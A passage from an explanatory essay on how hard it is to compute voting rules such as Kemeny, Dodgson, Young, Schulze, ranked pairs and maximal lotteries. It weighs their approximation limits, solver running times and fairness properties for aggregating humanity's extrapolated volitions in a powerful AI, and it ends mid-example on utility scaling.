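Scoring the Young rule by the number of people removed, instead of the number who remain, gives the same winners but a different approximation problem. Approximating the number removed within a factor of n^0.9, or *n* to any other fixed power below 1, is still NP-hard. For 8.2 billion people, n^0.9 is about 840 million. However, the proof uses profiles with far more alternatives than people, roughly 8 × 10¹⁸ for a population of this size, so it doesn't show that the Young rule is hard to approximate for billions of people with a short list of alternatives.

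### Approximations as rules in their own right

Designers could adopt an approximation as the official rule and judge it on its own merits. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2014) take this view in *Socially Desirable Approximations for Dodgson's Voting Rule* and look for approximations that behave better than the original. Dodgson's rule isn't *monotonic*, which means a winner can lose because a voter moves it up in their ranking. It also isn't *homogeneous*, since replacing each voter with the same number of identical copies can change the winner.

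Dodgson's rule can be made monotonic by adding extra winners. An alternative then wins if it is a Dodgson winner in the current profile, or in any profile that can be turned into the current one just by moving that alternative up. The resulting rule has ratio 2, which is provably the lowest possible for a monotonic rule. Finding its winners takes exponential time, but a polynomial-time version has at most twice the ratio of the step-by-step method, or about 15 for a thousand alternatives.

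Nicolaus Tideman's simplification of Dodgson's rule is homogeneous and monotonic. It adds up the margins by which each alternative loses to its rivals and elects the one with the lowest total, so it needs only the pairwise table. In the seven-person profile, A wins with a total of 1, while the others have 3 each. After rescaling, the rule's scores have a ratio on the order of m log m, and no homogeneous rule can improve on that order, even with unlimited computing time.

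Other properties rule out any useful ratio. One is *independence of clones*, which means that adding near-copies of an alternative doesn't change the outcome. If an approximation to Dodgson's rule has this property, its ratio grows at least in proportion to the number of people.

The 2014 paper also replies to the result about winners and near-losers. Dodgson rankings are hard to approximate when many alternatives have very similar scores, so which of them wins hardly matters by Dodgson's own standard. This is a good reply if the score measures what people care about. But two futures can need almost the same number of swaps to beat every rival and still be very different to live in, and people may care a great deal which one they get.

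If designers adopt a polynomial-time approximation as the official rule, its output is correct by definition, and anyone with the profile can check it by rerunning the calculation. The designers would still have to justify choosing that rule over other fast rules with similar approximation ratios. In the seven-person profile, pivot sorting elects A, B or C depending on which alternative it uses as the first pivot. To avoid choosing the winner themselves, the designers would have to commit to a method, and to a source for any random numbers it uses, before they knew the volitions.

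## Do worst-case results still bind as solvers and algorithms improve?

A machine needs an approximation only if it can't find the exact answer. NP-hardness concerns only the worst-case profiles, which may never come up. Peters and Madarasi's profiles encode graph problems, and there is no reason to expect humanity's volitions to do the same. Tests of exact solvers show how much the difference between worst-case and actual profiles matters for the Kemeny rule.

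### How exact solvers work

Exact Kemeny solvers often start from an *integer program*, a set of whole-number variables with linear conditions on them. For each pair of alternatives, one variable is 1 if the first ranks above the second and 0 if it ranks below. For every three alternatives, two conditions rule out the two possible cycles, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. The solver searches for the values that give the fewest disagreements with the input rankings. With 100 alternatives, there are 4,950 variables and 323,400 conditions.

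The solver first allows fractions, which gives the same linear program as in the method with ratio 4/3. If the solution contains only whole numbers, it is a Kemeny ranking. If it puts A half above B, the solver splits the problem into two branches, one with A above B and one with B above A. Each branch has its own linear program, whose minimum is a lower bound on the disagreements of any ranking in that branch. The solver drops a branch if this bound is no lower than the number of disagreements in the best ranking found so far. The number of branches can grow exponentially, but on many profiles it stays small.

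Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, report that a commercial solver's running time becomes unreasonable and unstable once there are about 100 alternatives, so they shrink the problem before running the solver.

One way is to split the alternatives into groups. If every alternative in an upper group beats every alternative in a lower group by a majority, a Kemeny ranking puts the whole upper group first. Otherwise some member of the lower group would stand directly above a member of the upper group, and swapping the two would reduce the number of disagreements. The solver can therefore rank each group separately. Two groups of 50 have 78,400 conditions in total, about a quarter of the original number.

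Another way is to fix the order of a pair in advance. Suppose X beats Y by a margin of 40, and only one alternative, Z, could be ranked between them. Y beats Z by 30 and Z beats X by 10. If a ranking has the order Y, Z, X, moving Y to just below X gains 40 and loses 30. Moving X to just above Y gains 40 and loses 10. Both moves improve the ranking, so X ranks above Y in every Kemeny ranking.

When many alternatives could stand between X and Y, the computer averages the losses from the two moves for each alternative and adds up the averages, counting negative ones as zero. Z contributes (30 + 10)/2 = 20. If the sum is below 40, at least one of the two moves must improve the ranking. Milosz and Hamel proposed this rule in 2020. The 2025 version uses whichever weighted average of the two losses gives the lowest sum, so it fixes the order of more pairs. Each fixed pair leaves fewer alternatives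 that could stand between other pairs, so the computer repeats the test until it fixes no new pairs.

These rules need only the pairwise table, so they take about as long for 8.2 billion people as for ten. In an example with eight alternatives and four people, the rules settled all 28 pairs, so the solver wasn't needed.

### Running times on artificial and real profiles

Phung and Hamel tested their method on 2,400 generated profiles, each with 100 alternatives and 5 to 20 people. They used a MacBook Air and a limit of 300 seconds per profile. The profiles came from the *Mallows model*, in which each person has a noisy copy of one shared ranking, and every swap away from it multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed number between 0 and 1. When this number is 0.75, a person orders two neighbours in the shared ranking correctly 57% of the time. At 0.98 this falls to 50.5%, close to random.

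The method solved all but four of these profiles within the time limit. Those four had only five people each and the highest noise level. At noise levels of 0.85 and 0.9, the solver ran 200 to 1,000 times faster on average than it did with ordinary splitting alone, even though the researchers had switched off the solver's own shortcuts for their method and left them on for the comparison.

They also tried about 5,300 profiles from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, with 20 to 1,080 alternatives. Again, the method failed to finish on only four of them. The table gives average times in seconds for the profiles with the least agreement. These times include applying the rules and setting up the integer program.

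| Alternatives | Profiles | With the pair rules | Standard solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–80 | 6 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| 81–120 | 51 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 121–160 | 36 | 2.0 | 27 |
| 161–700 | 199 | 2.2 | 41 |
| 200–320, hard to split | 431 | 1.5 | not run |
| 321–1,080, hard to split | 569 | 3.5 | not run |

In the last two rows, ordinary splitting leaves a group of more than 200 alternatives. The standard solver timed out so often on such profiles that the researchers left it out.

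Dynamic programming would take 40 trillion years on any profile with 100 alternatives, but a laptop solved most of those tested in a few seconds. The worst case is a very poor guide to how long profiles like these take to solve.

Some profiles remain slow. The four failures from PrefLib all had a group of more than 200 alternatives after ordinary splitting. Splitting can also stop working suddenly as noise increases, as it did in artificial profiles with 500 alternatives and ten people. At a noise level of 0.9, the rules fixed 98.9% of the pairs and cut the largest group from 484 alternatives to about 100. At 0.95, they still fixed 95% of the pairs, but the largest group contained 496 alternatives. The paper gives no solving times for these profiles.

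The pair rules are also weak on hard profiles with three people, because every margin there is 1. Any alternative that forms a cycle with X and Y, and could stand between them, adds 1 to the sum, so one such alternative stops the rule from fixing the pair.

It isn't clear how well these test results apply to volitions. The artificial profiles are all built around one shared ranking, so they test the effect of independent noise rather than lasting factions. Such noise hardly affects the majorities of billions of people. The PrefLib profiles are better evidence because they come from real preferences, but most of the large ones have at most a few dozen rankings.

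### Proving that one answer is the best

The same linear programs can supply evidence that a ranking is optimal. Many optimal rankings have short proofs of optimality, but probably not all do, because recognizing a Kemeny ranking is coNP-complete.

Cycles in the graph of majorities give a lower bound on the total margin that any ranking must reverse. Each arrow in the graph has a margin, and some cycles are given weights so that the cycles through any one arrow have a total weight no larger than its margin. Every ranking reverses at least one arrow in each cycle, so the margins it reverses add up to at least the total weight of the cycles. A linear program can find the weights that give the highest such bound, and anyone can check them by addition.

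Unlike the separate cycles used earlier for the seven-person profile, these cycles can share arrows. Suppose there are six alternatives, and nine pairs have a margin of 2 while the other six are tied. The nine arrows make up these three cycles:

- A to B to C to D and back to A;
- C to D to E to F and back to C;
- E to F to A to B and back to E.

Any two cycles in this graph share an arrow, so counting cycles that share no arrows gives a lower bound of only 2 on the total margin a ranking must reverse. If each of the three cycles has weight 1, the cycles through any one arrow have a total weight of at most 2, and all three together have weight 3. Every ranking therefore reverses margins that add up to at least 3. All the margins are even, so the total is at least 4. The ranking B, D, E, F, A, C is optimal because it reverses only the arrows from A to B and from C to D, whose margins add up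 to exactly 4.

A machine could publish such weights along with its ranking, so people wouldn't have to trust its solver. Phung and Hamel warn that commercial solvers round numbers and often return slightly worse rankings for difficult inputs. Phung and Hamel's own pair rules use only whole numbers. If the weights don't prove the ranking optimal, the machine would also have to publish a bound for each branch the solver explored, and there could be exponentially many.

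### Do hard profiles survive random noise?

Constructions of hard profiles put every alternative in a carefully chosen place, so a little random variation in people's volitions might destroy the pattern. *Smoothed analysis* tests this. An adversary chooses the worst input, random noise changes it slightly, and the analyst works out how long a method takes on average. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng used this approach to explain why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice even though it takes exponential time on some inputs.

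Xia and Zheng (2020), in *The Smoothed Complexity of Computing Kemeny and Slater Rankings*, applied smoothed analysis to voting. The adversary assigns each person a ranking, and the person's actual ranking is a noisy copy of it, for example under the Mallows model. With three alternatives and a noise level of 0.5, a person assigned A, B, C keeps that ranking with probability 38% and ends up with the reverse with probability 5%. They proved that if some method for either the Kemeny or the Slater rule had a polynomial average running time whatever the adversary assigned, randomized methods could solve every problem in NP quickly, with only a small chance of missing a "yes" answer. Most complexity theorists don't believe this is possible.

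Xia and Zheng (2022), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, used a much noisier model in which each person keeps the assigned ranking with some small probability and otherwise gets a completely random one. Finding the lowest Kemeny score remains hard in this model.

A rough calculation suggests why so much noise doesn't help. Suppose each of 8.2 billion people keeps the assigned ranking with probability 1 in 1,000 and otherwise gets a random one. If the assigned rankings split two to one on a pair, the expected margin is about 2.7 million. The random rankings typically shift that margin by only about 90,000, so the majorities keep their directions and the cycles remain.

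The same noise makes Dodgson's rule easy to compute. With 100 alternatives, X stands directly below any given rival in about 82 million of the random rankings. X needs at most about 4 million more supporters against that rival, and can gain each with one swap. X is directly below at most one alternative in any ranking, so the swaps for different rivals never conflict. X's Dodgson score is therefore the total number of missing supporters across all rivals.

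The Dodgson and Young rules stay hard to compute under noise that rarely changes the top places in voters' rankings and shuffles the rest, because an adversary can put a hard profile in those top places.

In their earlier paper, Xia and Zheng showed that if the assigned rankings are close together and the noise is small, the distance-based method of Betzler and colleagues runs in polynomial time with high probability. They also found that "fast on average" needs a careful definition, because under one that other researchers had proposed for voting, even checking all m! rankings is fast.

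The noise in these models probably doesn't resemble anything in extrapolated volitions. If it represents people's mistakes, a correct extrapolation has already removed it. If it represents individual taste, some of it would remain, but the models treat each person's noise as independent, whereas people who share an upbringing or accept the same moral argument would vary together. Humanity's values also aren't chosen by an adversary. The theorems disprove the idea that a little randomness always makes the Kemeny rule easy to compute, but they don't show that humanity's profile would be hard.

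### The hypotheses that fell in October 2026

Better algorithms could also weaken the worst-case results. The *3-SAT* problem asks whether some choice of true or false for *v* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every choice takes 2ᵛ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that, for some fixed ε above zero, every method needs at least 2^(εv) steps. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Their algorithms also refute a stronger version, as *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) explains.

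*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new running time as 2^(O(v log log v / √(log v))). The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *v*, but only for enormous inputs. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, the exponent is still 97% of *v* at a million variables and reaches half of *v* at 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, variables.

The refutation removes the support for any lower bound on a ranking problem whose proof assumed the hypothesis. Such a proof translates a 3-SAT formula of size *s* into a preference profile with *m* alternatives. If *m* is about *s*², for example, the hypothesis ruled out any algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than √*m*.

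Brunner and colleagues show that many of these bounds still hold in a slightly weaker form. Their argument assumes the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no method can decide whether a general logical formula of length L is satisfiable in 2^(L^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms aren't fast enough to contradict this. Under this older hypothesis, the translation in the example still rules out a running time of 2^(m^0.49).

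The proofs that the Kemeny, Slater, Dodgson and Young rules are NP-hard do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so they remain valid. Whether P equals NP is still open.

The new algorithms speed up many selection problems. In *Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set*, Chen, Jiang and Zhu (2026) study how to select elements so that each of several sets contains exactly one of them. They express a problem with *r* elements using at most 2*r* true-or-false variables, so the new running time is subexponential in *r*. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) notes that a speed-up carries over in particular when the formula's size grows only in proportion to the quantity used to measure the problem.

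Rankings don't seem to fit this pattern. There are *m*! possible orders of *m* alternatives, so writing one down takes about *m* log *m* bits, or 525 bits for 100 alternatives. With that many variables, the exponent in the new running time is about *m* × √(log *m*) × log log *m*, which is larger than *m*. Translating the problem directly into 3-SAT would therefore be slower than dynamic programming, which already finds a Kemeny ranking with an exponent of about *m*.

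Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes a similar obstacle for a problem that requires one choice from each row of a square grid. Direct encodings either use too many variables or need conditions that get longer as the grid grows.

Algorithms for some problems about orders do get faster. *Faster #PPM from faster #3SAT* (2026) is about counting the copies of a short pattern inside a longer order. The longer order is given, and each copy is a selection of positions in it, so the problem is closer to selection than to finding a new ranking.

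There was already a subexponential algorithm for the feedback arc set problem on tournaments before the hypothesis was disproved. But its running time is subexponential in the number of arrows a ranking must reverse. That number can grow like *m*², so an exponent proportional to its square root can still grow like *m*.

None of these papers settles whether a computer can find a Kemeny ranking in time subexponential in *m*, and the question appears to be open. A better translation might avoid writing down the whole order.

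Even a subexponential method for the Kemeny rule could take a long time on the worst profiles. If the exponent fell from *m*, the number of alternatives, to m^0.9, the search with 100 alternatives would take about 300 years instead of 40 trillion at a billion steps a second. With a thousand alternatives, the exponent would have to fall to m^0.6 for the search to take about 300 years.

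## Which rules can be computed quickly, and what do they give up?

A designer can also avoid the Kemeny rule's hard cases by choosing a different rule. Borda, Copeland, Schulze, ranked pairs and maximal lotteries all need only the table of pairwise counts, so after the tally their running time depends on the number of alternatives, *m*, and hardly at all on the number of people, *n*. All five run in polynomial time on every profile, except for one version of ranked pairs. In the seven-person profile, the margins they use are 3 for A over B, 3 for B over C and 1 for C over A.

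### Adding points and counting wins

The Borda rule only requires adding up the rows of the table, which takes about m² additions. In the seven-person profile, A gets 5 + 3 = 8 points, B gets 2 + 5 = 7 and C gets 4 + 2 = 6.

Borda can fail to choose an alternative that beats every rival head-to-head, as it did with A in the earlier five-person example, where three people rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. Adding a near-copy of one alternative can also change the winner. With only A and B in the same example, A wins by 3 points to 2. C is a near-copy of B that everyone ranks directly below it. Adding C gives B a point from all five people but A a point from only three, so B wins by 7 to 6.

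Adding enough near-copies of an option can overturn almost any majority against it. Suppose 99 of every 100 people prefer A to B, and the list also has 99 near-copies of B, which everyone ranks in the same order just below B. For every 100 people, A then gets 9,900 points and B gets 9,901. This is a serious problem for a machine that draws up its own list of possible futures, because the list could easily contain a hundred variants of one plan and only one version of another.

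Brandt and colleagues describe two repairs that are quick to compute. Black's rule elects the alternative that beats every rival if there is one, and otherwise uses Borda scores. Nanson's rule drops every alternative with a below-average Borda score, recalculates the scores and repeats. In the seven-person profile the average Borda score is 7, so C is dropped, and A then beats B by 5 to 2. Near-copies of an alternative can still change the result under both rules.

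The *Copeland rule* gives an alternative a point for each rival it beats and subtracts one for each rival that beats it. Computing the scores also takes about m² steps. In the seven-person profile, each alternative beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three score 0.

Ties like this are common because the rule ignores the size of a majority. Even if A beat B by 8.1 billion people to 0.1 billion and C beat A by a handful, a cycle of three would still be a three-way tie. Near-copies can change the result here too. If the seven people all rank a copy of B just below B, A and B each beat two rivals and lose to one, so they tie for first place without C.

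### The strongest chain of majorities

Markus Schulze's method also compares alternatives indirectly, through chains of majorities. A chain is as strong as its smallest margin, and X ranks above Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to X.

The computer starts with the direct margins, counting a defeat as negative. It then takes each alternative in turn as a possible stop on the way and checks, for every pair, whether going through that stop gives a stronger chain:

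- Through A, the chain from C to B has margins 1 and 3, so its strength is 1, up from −3.
- Through B, the chain from A to C has margins 3 and 3, so its strength is 3, up from −1.
- Through C, the chain from B to A has margins 3 and 1, so its strength is 1, up from −3.

The strongest chains are therefore:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | – | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | – |

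A ranks above B, B above C and A above C, each by 3 to 1, so the ranking is A, B, C. With *m* stops for each of about *m*² pairs, the method takes about *m*³ steps. At a billion steps a second, that is about one second for 1,000 alternatives.

Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2021), in *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method*, reduced the time for finding all the winners to about m² log⁴ m steps. Their method draws arrows in both directions between every two alternatives, so that each can reach every other, and then deletes the arrows from the weakest up. When deletions leave some members of a group unable to reach others, the group splits, and the method keeps only the parts that no remaining arrow enters. In the seven-person profile, nothing splits until the method deletes the arrow from C to A. No arrow then leads to A, so A is the only winner.

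The table has about m² entries, so no method that reads all of it could be much faster. But the logarithmic factor is so large that, with logarithms to base 2 and no hidden constants, the new method takes fewer steps than the old one only above 65,536 alternatives. The same paper also shows that, given the table, anyone can check in about m² steps that a particular alternative is a Schulze winner, which is more useful than the speedup for a machine whose choices have to be justified. Recognizing a Kemeny ranking, by contrast, is coNP-complete.

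Sornat and colleagues also studied the tally itself. When there are many more people than alternatives, fast matrix multiplication reduces the work from nm² steps to roughly nm^1.69. With 1,000 alternatives, that saves a factor of about eight at best, before counting the large overheads of such methods. When there are about as many people as alternatives, they show that building the table is equivalent to a problem called *dominance product*, which compares the rows of one grid of numbers with the columns of another. In thirty years, nobody had found a method for that problem with an exponent below 2.5. Finding a Schulze winner without building the table would be nearly as hard to speed up.

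The Schulze method elects an alternative that beats every rival whenever one exists, and near-copies of an alternative don't affect the result. It gives up *reinforcement*, which requires that if two separate populations would both accept a result, the combined population accepts it too. Suppose two people rank A > B > C, two rank B > C > A, and two rank C > A > B. These preferences form a balanced cycle, so all three alternatives tie. In a second group, two people rank B > A > C and one ranks A > B > C, so B wins. Both groups accept B, but when they are combined, A beats each rival by 5 to 4 and wins instead.

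Every rule that returns alternatives and always elects one that beats every rival, whenever one exists, breaks reinforcement in this way. Brandt and colleagues consider a related failure somewhat more serious. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that if such a rule always picks a single winner from four or more alternatives, counting an extra person sometimes produces a result that person likes less. People can't abstain when a machine already has everyone's volition, but some could still be worse off because it counted their wishes.

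### Ranked pairs and the cost of treating ties fairly

In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed *ranked pairs*, which goes through the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest and locks in each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already locked. In the seven-person profile, it locks A over B and B over C. It skips C over A, which would complete a cycle, so the ranking is A, B, C. If a fixed list breaks ties between equal margins, the method takes about m³ steps after the tally.

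In this profile, the margin between A and B equals the margin between B and C, but the result is the same whichever pair is considered first. In other profiles the order decides the winner, so breaking ties with a fixed list favours some alternatives in advance. This violates *neutrality*, the requirement to treat all alternatives alike. Tideman's original version avoids this by accepting every alternative that wins under at least one way of breaking the ties.

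The number of ways can grow exponentially. Brill and Fischer (2012), in *The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given alternative wins under any of them. Their proof starts from a list of true-or-false conditions, as in 3-SAT, and asks whether an alternative D can win. Each variable becomes four alternatives, T, T\*, F and F\*, with these majorities:

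- T beats F\* and F beats T\*, both by a margin of 4;
- T\* beats T and F\* beats F, both by a margin of 2.

The method locks the two larger majorities first. Also locking both smaller ones would complete a cycle, so the method can lock only one of them, and the tie-break determines which. Locking T\* over T makes the variable true, and locking F\* over F makes it false.

Each condition is also an alternative, and it beats D by 2. D can finish above it only if the method first locks a chain from D through T\* and T to the condition, or from D through F\* and F to the condition. The construction includes the last step of a chain only if that value of the variable satisfies the condition. So D wins under some tie-break exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every condition. Bachmeier and colleagues showed that eight people are enough to produce such profiles.

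*The River Method* (2025) points out that exact ties between margins are rare when there are many people. They become more common as the number of alternatives grows. Among 8.2 billion people, a margin can have about 4.1 billion different sizes. If margins were spread evenly over these sizes, the 435 pairs of 30 alternatives would almost never include two with equal margins, but the 499,500 pairs of 1,000 alternatives would include about 30 such ties. Most of these would be harmless, because the order of two majorities matters only if locking one can help to block the other.

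There are several ways to avoid the NP-complete problem. One is to settle all ties by one person's ranking. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) shows that this makes the method both fast and immune to near-copies, but it gives that person more influence than any other. Another is to use River, a close relative of ranked pairs that allows at most one locked majority against any alternative. The locked majorities then form a tree with the winner at its root. In *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method*, Döring, Malanowski and Neubert (2025) proved that a computer can find every alternative that wins under some tie-break in polynomial time. So neutrality makes ranked pairs hard to compute, but not every rule in its family.

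Ranked pairs is also hard to split across processors. Csar and colleagues proved it P-complete even with a fixed tie-break, whereas the Schulze method suits parallel computing. This hardly matters for 1,000 alternatives, since one processor needs about a second.

### Leaving a cycle to chance

A *maximal lottery* gives each alternative a probability of winning. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, describe it as the best strategy in a game. Two players each name an alternative without knowing the other's choice. If a majority prefers one player's alternative to the other's, that player receives the majority's margin in points from the opponent. In the seven-person profile, always naming A is a bad strategy because the opponent can win by naming C. A player does better by choosing at random, with probabilities that prevent the opponent from gaining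 points on average, whatever the opponent names.

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the probabilities of naming A, B and C. The player's average points must not be negative against any answer:

- against A: c − 3b ≥ 0;
- against B: 3a − 3c ≥ 0;
- against C: 3b − a ≥ 0.

So *c* is at least 3b, *a* is at least *c*, and 3b is at least *a*, which is possible only if all three are equal. The probabilities add up to 1, so A gets 3/7, B 1/7 and C 3/7. C comes last under Borda, Schulze and ranked pairs, but here it has the same chance as A because it is the only alternative that beats A.

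In general the computer solves a linear program with one variable and one such condition for each alternative, which takes polynomial time. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a solution exists. If one alternative beats every rival, it gets probability 1. Otherwise more than one alternative gets a positive probability. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the spread of probabilities then reflects the unresolved disagreement.

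The lottery has properties that no rule without chance can combine. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, consider rules that meet a few mild technical conditions, such as giving the same result when everyone is copied. Maximal lotteries are the only ones with both of these properties:

- If two populations accept the same lottery, so does the combined population.
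- Near-copies of an alternative share its probability without changing anyone else's, and they share it in the proportions they would get if they were the only alternatives.

They also prove that no rule without chance has even the first property together with a weaker version of the second.

Choosing by lottery has an obvious drawback when the alternatives are futures for humanity. Brandl and colleagues suggest lotteries for frequent choices, such as where coworkers have lunch, because luck evens out over many draws. They concede that a lottery for the US presidency would be highly controversial. A machine that settles humanity's future draws only once, so luck has no chance to even out. The lottery can also put its probability on two alternatives that nearly half the population dreads, rather than on anything close to a sensible compromise.

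In simulations by Brandl and colleagues with up to 30 alternatives, the lottery chose among fewer than four on average. In other simulations with 15 voters, the chance that one alternative beat every rival fell from 98% with three alternatives to 59% with fifty, so the lottery picks at random more often when the list is longer. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) warns that a small change in the population can also change the probabilities sharply. Suppose A beats B and B beats C by three billion people each, and C beats A by a single person. A and C then each have almost exactly half the probability. If one person switches from preferring C to preferring A, A beats both rivals and is certain to be chosen.

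Some choices don't require a random draw. Brandl and colleagues point out that the probabilities can also represent shares of a budget or of time. A machine that "does not guess" could instead treat any lottery without a certain winner as a sign of incoherence and leave the question pending.

### A majority that decides everything

Copeland, Schulze, ranked pairs, maximal lotteries, Kemeny, Dodgson and Young all elect an alternative that beats every rival whenever one exists. Social choice theorists usually consider this property a virtue. Thomas Cederborg, who writes about what goals to give a powerful AI, objects that it lets a bare majority with fixed views decide everything, including what happens to the minority.

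Suppose 51% of people rank three futures H, S, N, and 49% rank them S, N, H. In H, the majority takes everything from the minority; in S, they share; and in N, nothing changes. H beats both rivals with 51% support, so every rule just named elects it. About 4.18 billion people decide the outcome for the other 4.02 billion, even if they only slightly prefer H to S. If the same 51% agree on every other question too, the minority has no influence over anything. In an ordinary democracy, courts may protect the minority, and the majority may break up before the next election, but a machine that acts once and permanently might prevent both.

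Yudkowsky hopes that people who knew more and thought longer wouldn't want H. He may well be right, but then the extrapolation protects the minority and the aggregation rule adds no protection. If the majority is still hostile after extrapolation, these rules give it everything it wants.

One response is to require more than a bare majority. With a threshold of 80%, the machine can't rank H above anything, but it can still rank S above N, as everyone does. This is a good result and takes almost no computation. But it only protects minorities that are large enough, and an 80% threshold does nothing for a group of 1%, which is 82 million people. Requiring unanimity would protect everyone, but it would also let one person block S. A threshold also doesn't help people whose situation is already bad, because they stay in it when no change gets enough support.

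Borda does better than the majority rules in this example. For every 100 people, S gets 149 points, H gets 102 and N gets 49. But adding a near-copy of H that everyone ranks just below H gives H 202 points and S only 198, so the minority loses its protection.

Counting strength of preference could protect a minority that has more at stake. If 51 of every 100 people each gain 1 from H compared with S, and the other 49 each lose 10, the losses total 490 and the gains only 51. But the machine then needs a common scale for different people's gains and losses, and a majority that wished strongly enough to harm others would still win.

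The designers could also limit what the rule may decide, by removing futures like H from the list or giving each person a veto over certain things done to them. Checking a list against such limits is usually much easier than finding a Kemeny ranking. But the designers would have to choose the limits themselves, and a machine that acts on people's combined volitions was supposed to spare them such choices.

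### The conditions that only the Kemeny rule meets

No single property in this comparison makes a rule hard to compute. The Schulze method runs in polynomial time, and it treats all people and all alternatives alike, is immune to near-copies, and elects any alternative that beats every rival. The known hardness result applies to rules that must also produce a full ranking and satisfy reinforcement.

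In 1978 H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved that the Kemeny rule is the only neutral rule for producing rankings that both follows pairwise majorities in Condorcet's sense and satisfies reinforcement. They defined reinforcement to mean that if a rule selects some of the same rankings for two populations, it must select exactly those rankings for the combined population. Anyone who insists on all these conditions must therefore accept an NP-hard computation. This is the kind of impracticality theorem that Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick had in mind.

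The Kemeny rule satisfies reinforcement because disagreements add up. If a ranking has the fewest disagreements with each of two populations, it also has the fewest with both together. The nine-person example doesn't violate reinforcement, because the two groups have no winning ranking in common. The rule selects A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B for the group of six, but only B, A, C for the group of three. Maximal lotteries don't violate it in this example either, since the lottery for the first group gives each alternative a probability of one third and the lottery for the second gives B a probability of 1.

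| Rule | Work after the tally | Elects an alternative that beats every rival | Immune to near-copies | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | m² | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland | m² | Yes | No | No |
| Schulze | m³ or less | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ranked pairs, one person breaking ties | m³ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lottery | A linear program | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a weaker form |
| Kemeny | NP-hard | Yes | No | Yes, for rankings |

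The Kemeny rule is hard to compute, and it still isn't immune to near-copies. Its main advantage over the Schulze method in this table is reinforcement, and Brandt and colleagues note that few critics fault a rule for lacking it. Reinforcement has some practical value, because without it an organizer can sometimes change a result by splitting or merging populations. But a machine that combines everyone's volitions in a single calculation never has to merge two results. It would need reinforcement mainly if the designers later expanded the population, for example to include future generations or animals.

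## Does adding up strengths of preference avoid the problem?

A utility function records how strongly someone prefers A to B, which a ranking doesn't. If the extrapolation produces a utility function for each person, the machine can add up everyone's numbers for each alternative and choose the one with the highest total.

Adding up strengths of preference for *n* people and *m* alternatives takes n × m additions, plus as many multiplications if some people's numbers count for more. For 8.2 billion people and 1,000 alternatives, one processor doing a billion additions a second needs about 2.3 hours, compared with 47 days for the pairwise tally. Sorting the totals gives a full ranking, so no NP-hard search is needed.

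Totals also can't form a cycle, because if A's total is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's. In the seven-person profile, suppose everyone gives 1 to their first choice, 0.5 to their second and 0 to their third. A gets 4, B gets 3.5 and C gets 3, so A wins. Four of the seven people still prefer C to A, but this rule doesn't count majorities. If the two people who rank C first care ten times as much as the others, the totals become 13 for A, 3.5 for B and 21 for C, so C wins with the same rankings.

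### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding in 1955. His theorem concerns lotteries over alternatives, such as a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of B, and it has three conditions:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries are consistent enough for a utility function to describe them, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.
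- The collective preferences are consistent in the same way.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the collective is indifferent too.

It follows that the collective utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant. If the collective must also prefer one lottery to another whenever somebody does and nobody has the opposite preference, the weights can all be positive.

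The proof starts from the third condition, which implies that the collective value of a lottery depends only on the expected utility it gives each person. Tossing a fair coin between two lotteries gives each person the average of their two expected utilities. By the second condition, the collective value of the coin toss is also the average of the two lotteries' collective values. Harsanyi showed that any function with this averaging property is a weighted sum plus a constant.

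Peter Diamond objected to the second condition in 1967. Suppose Ann and Bob both need the last seat in a lifeboat, and saving either adds the same amount to the total. Giving Ann the seat then counts as exactly as good as tossing a coin for it, although many people think the coin is fairer. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Extrapolation might help, since people who had all the machine's information would have fewer reasons to disagree.

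But the theorem doesn't fix the weights. A person's choices between lotteries determine their utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by seven, or adding a hundred to each, gives numbers that describe the same choices. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until someone decides how large a unit of Ann's utility is compared with a unit of Bob's.

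### The choice of scale

Adding up strengths of preference is easy, but the outcome can depend on the scale used to measure them. In Yudkowsky's example of 60% against 10%, the minority wins by 0.7 to 0.6 if its members care seven times as much and the other 30% don't care. If the machine instead assigns 0 to the worst alternative and 1 to the best for each person who has a preference, the minority loses by 0.6 to 0.1.

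With only two alternatives, stretching everyone's scale to the same range turns the sum into a majority vote. With more, the result can depend on alternatives that nobody wants. Suppose three people have these utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second person | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Third person | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0 |

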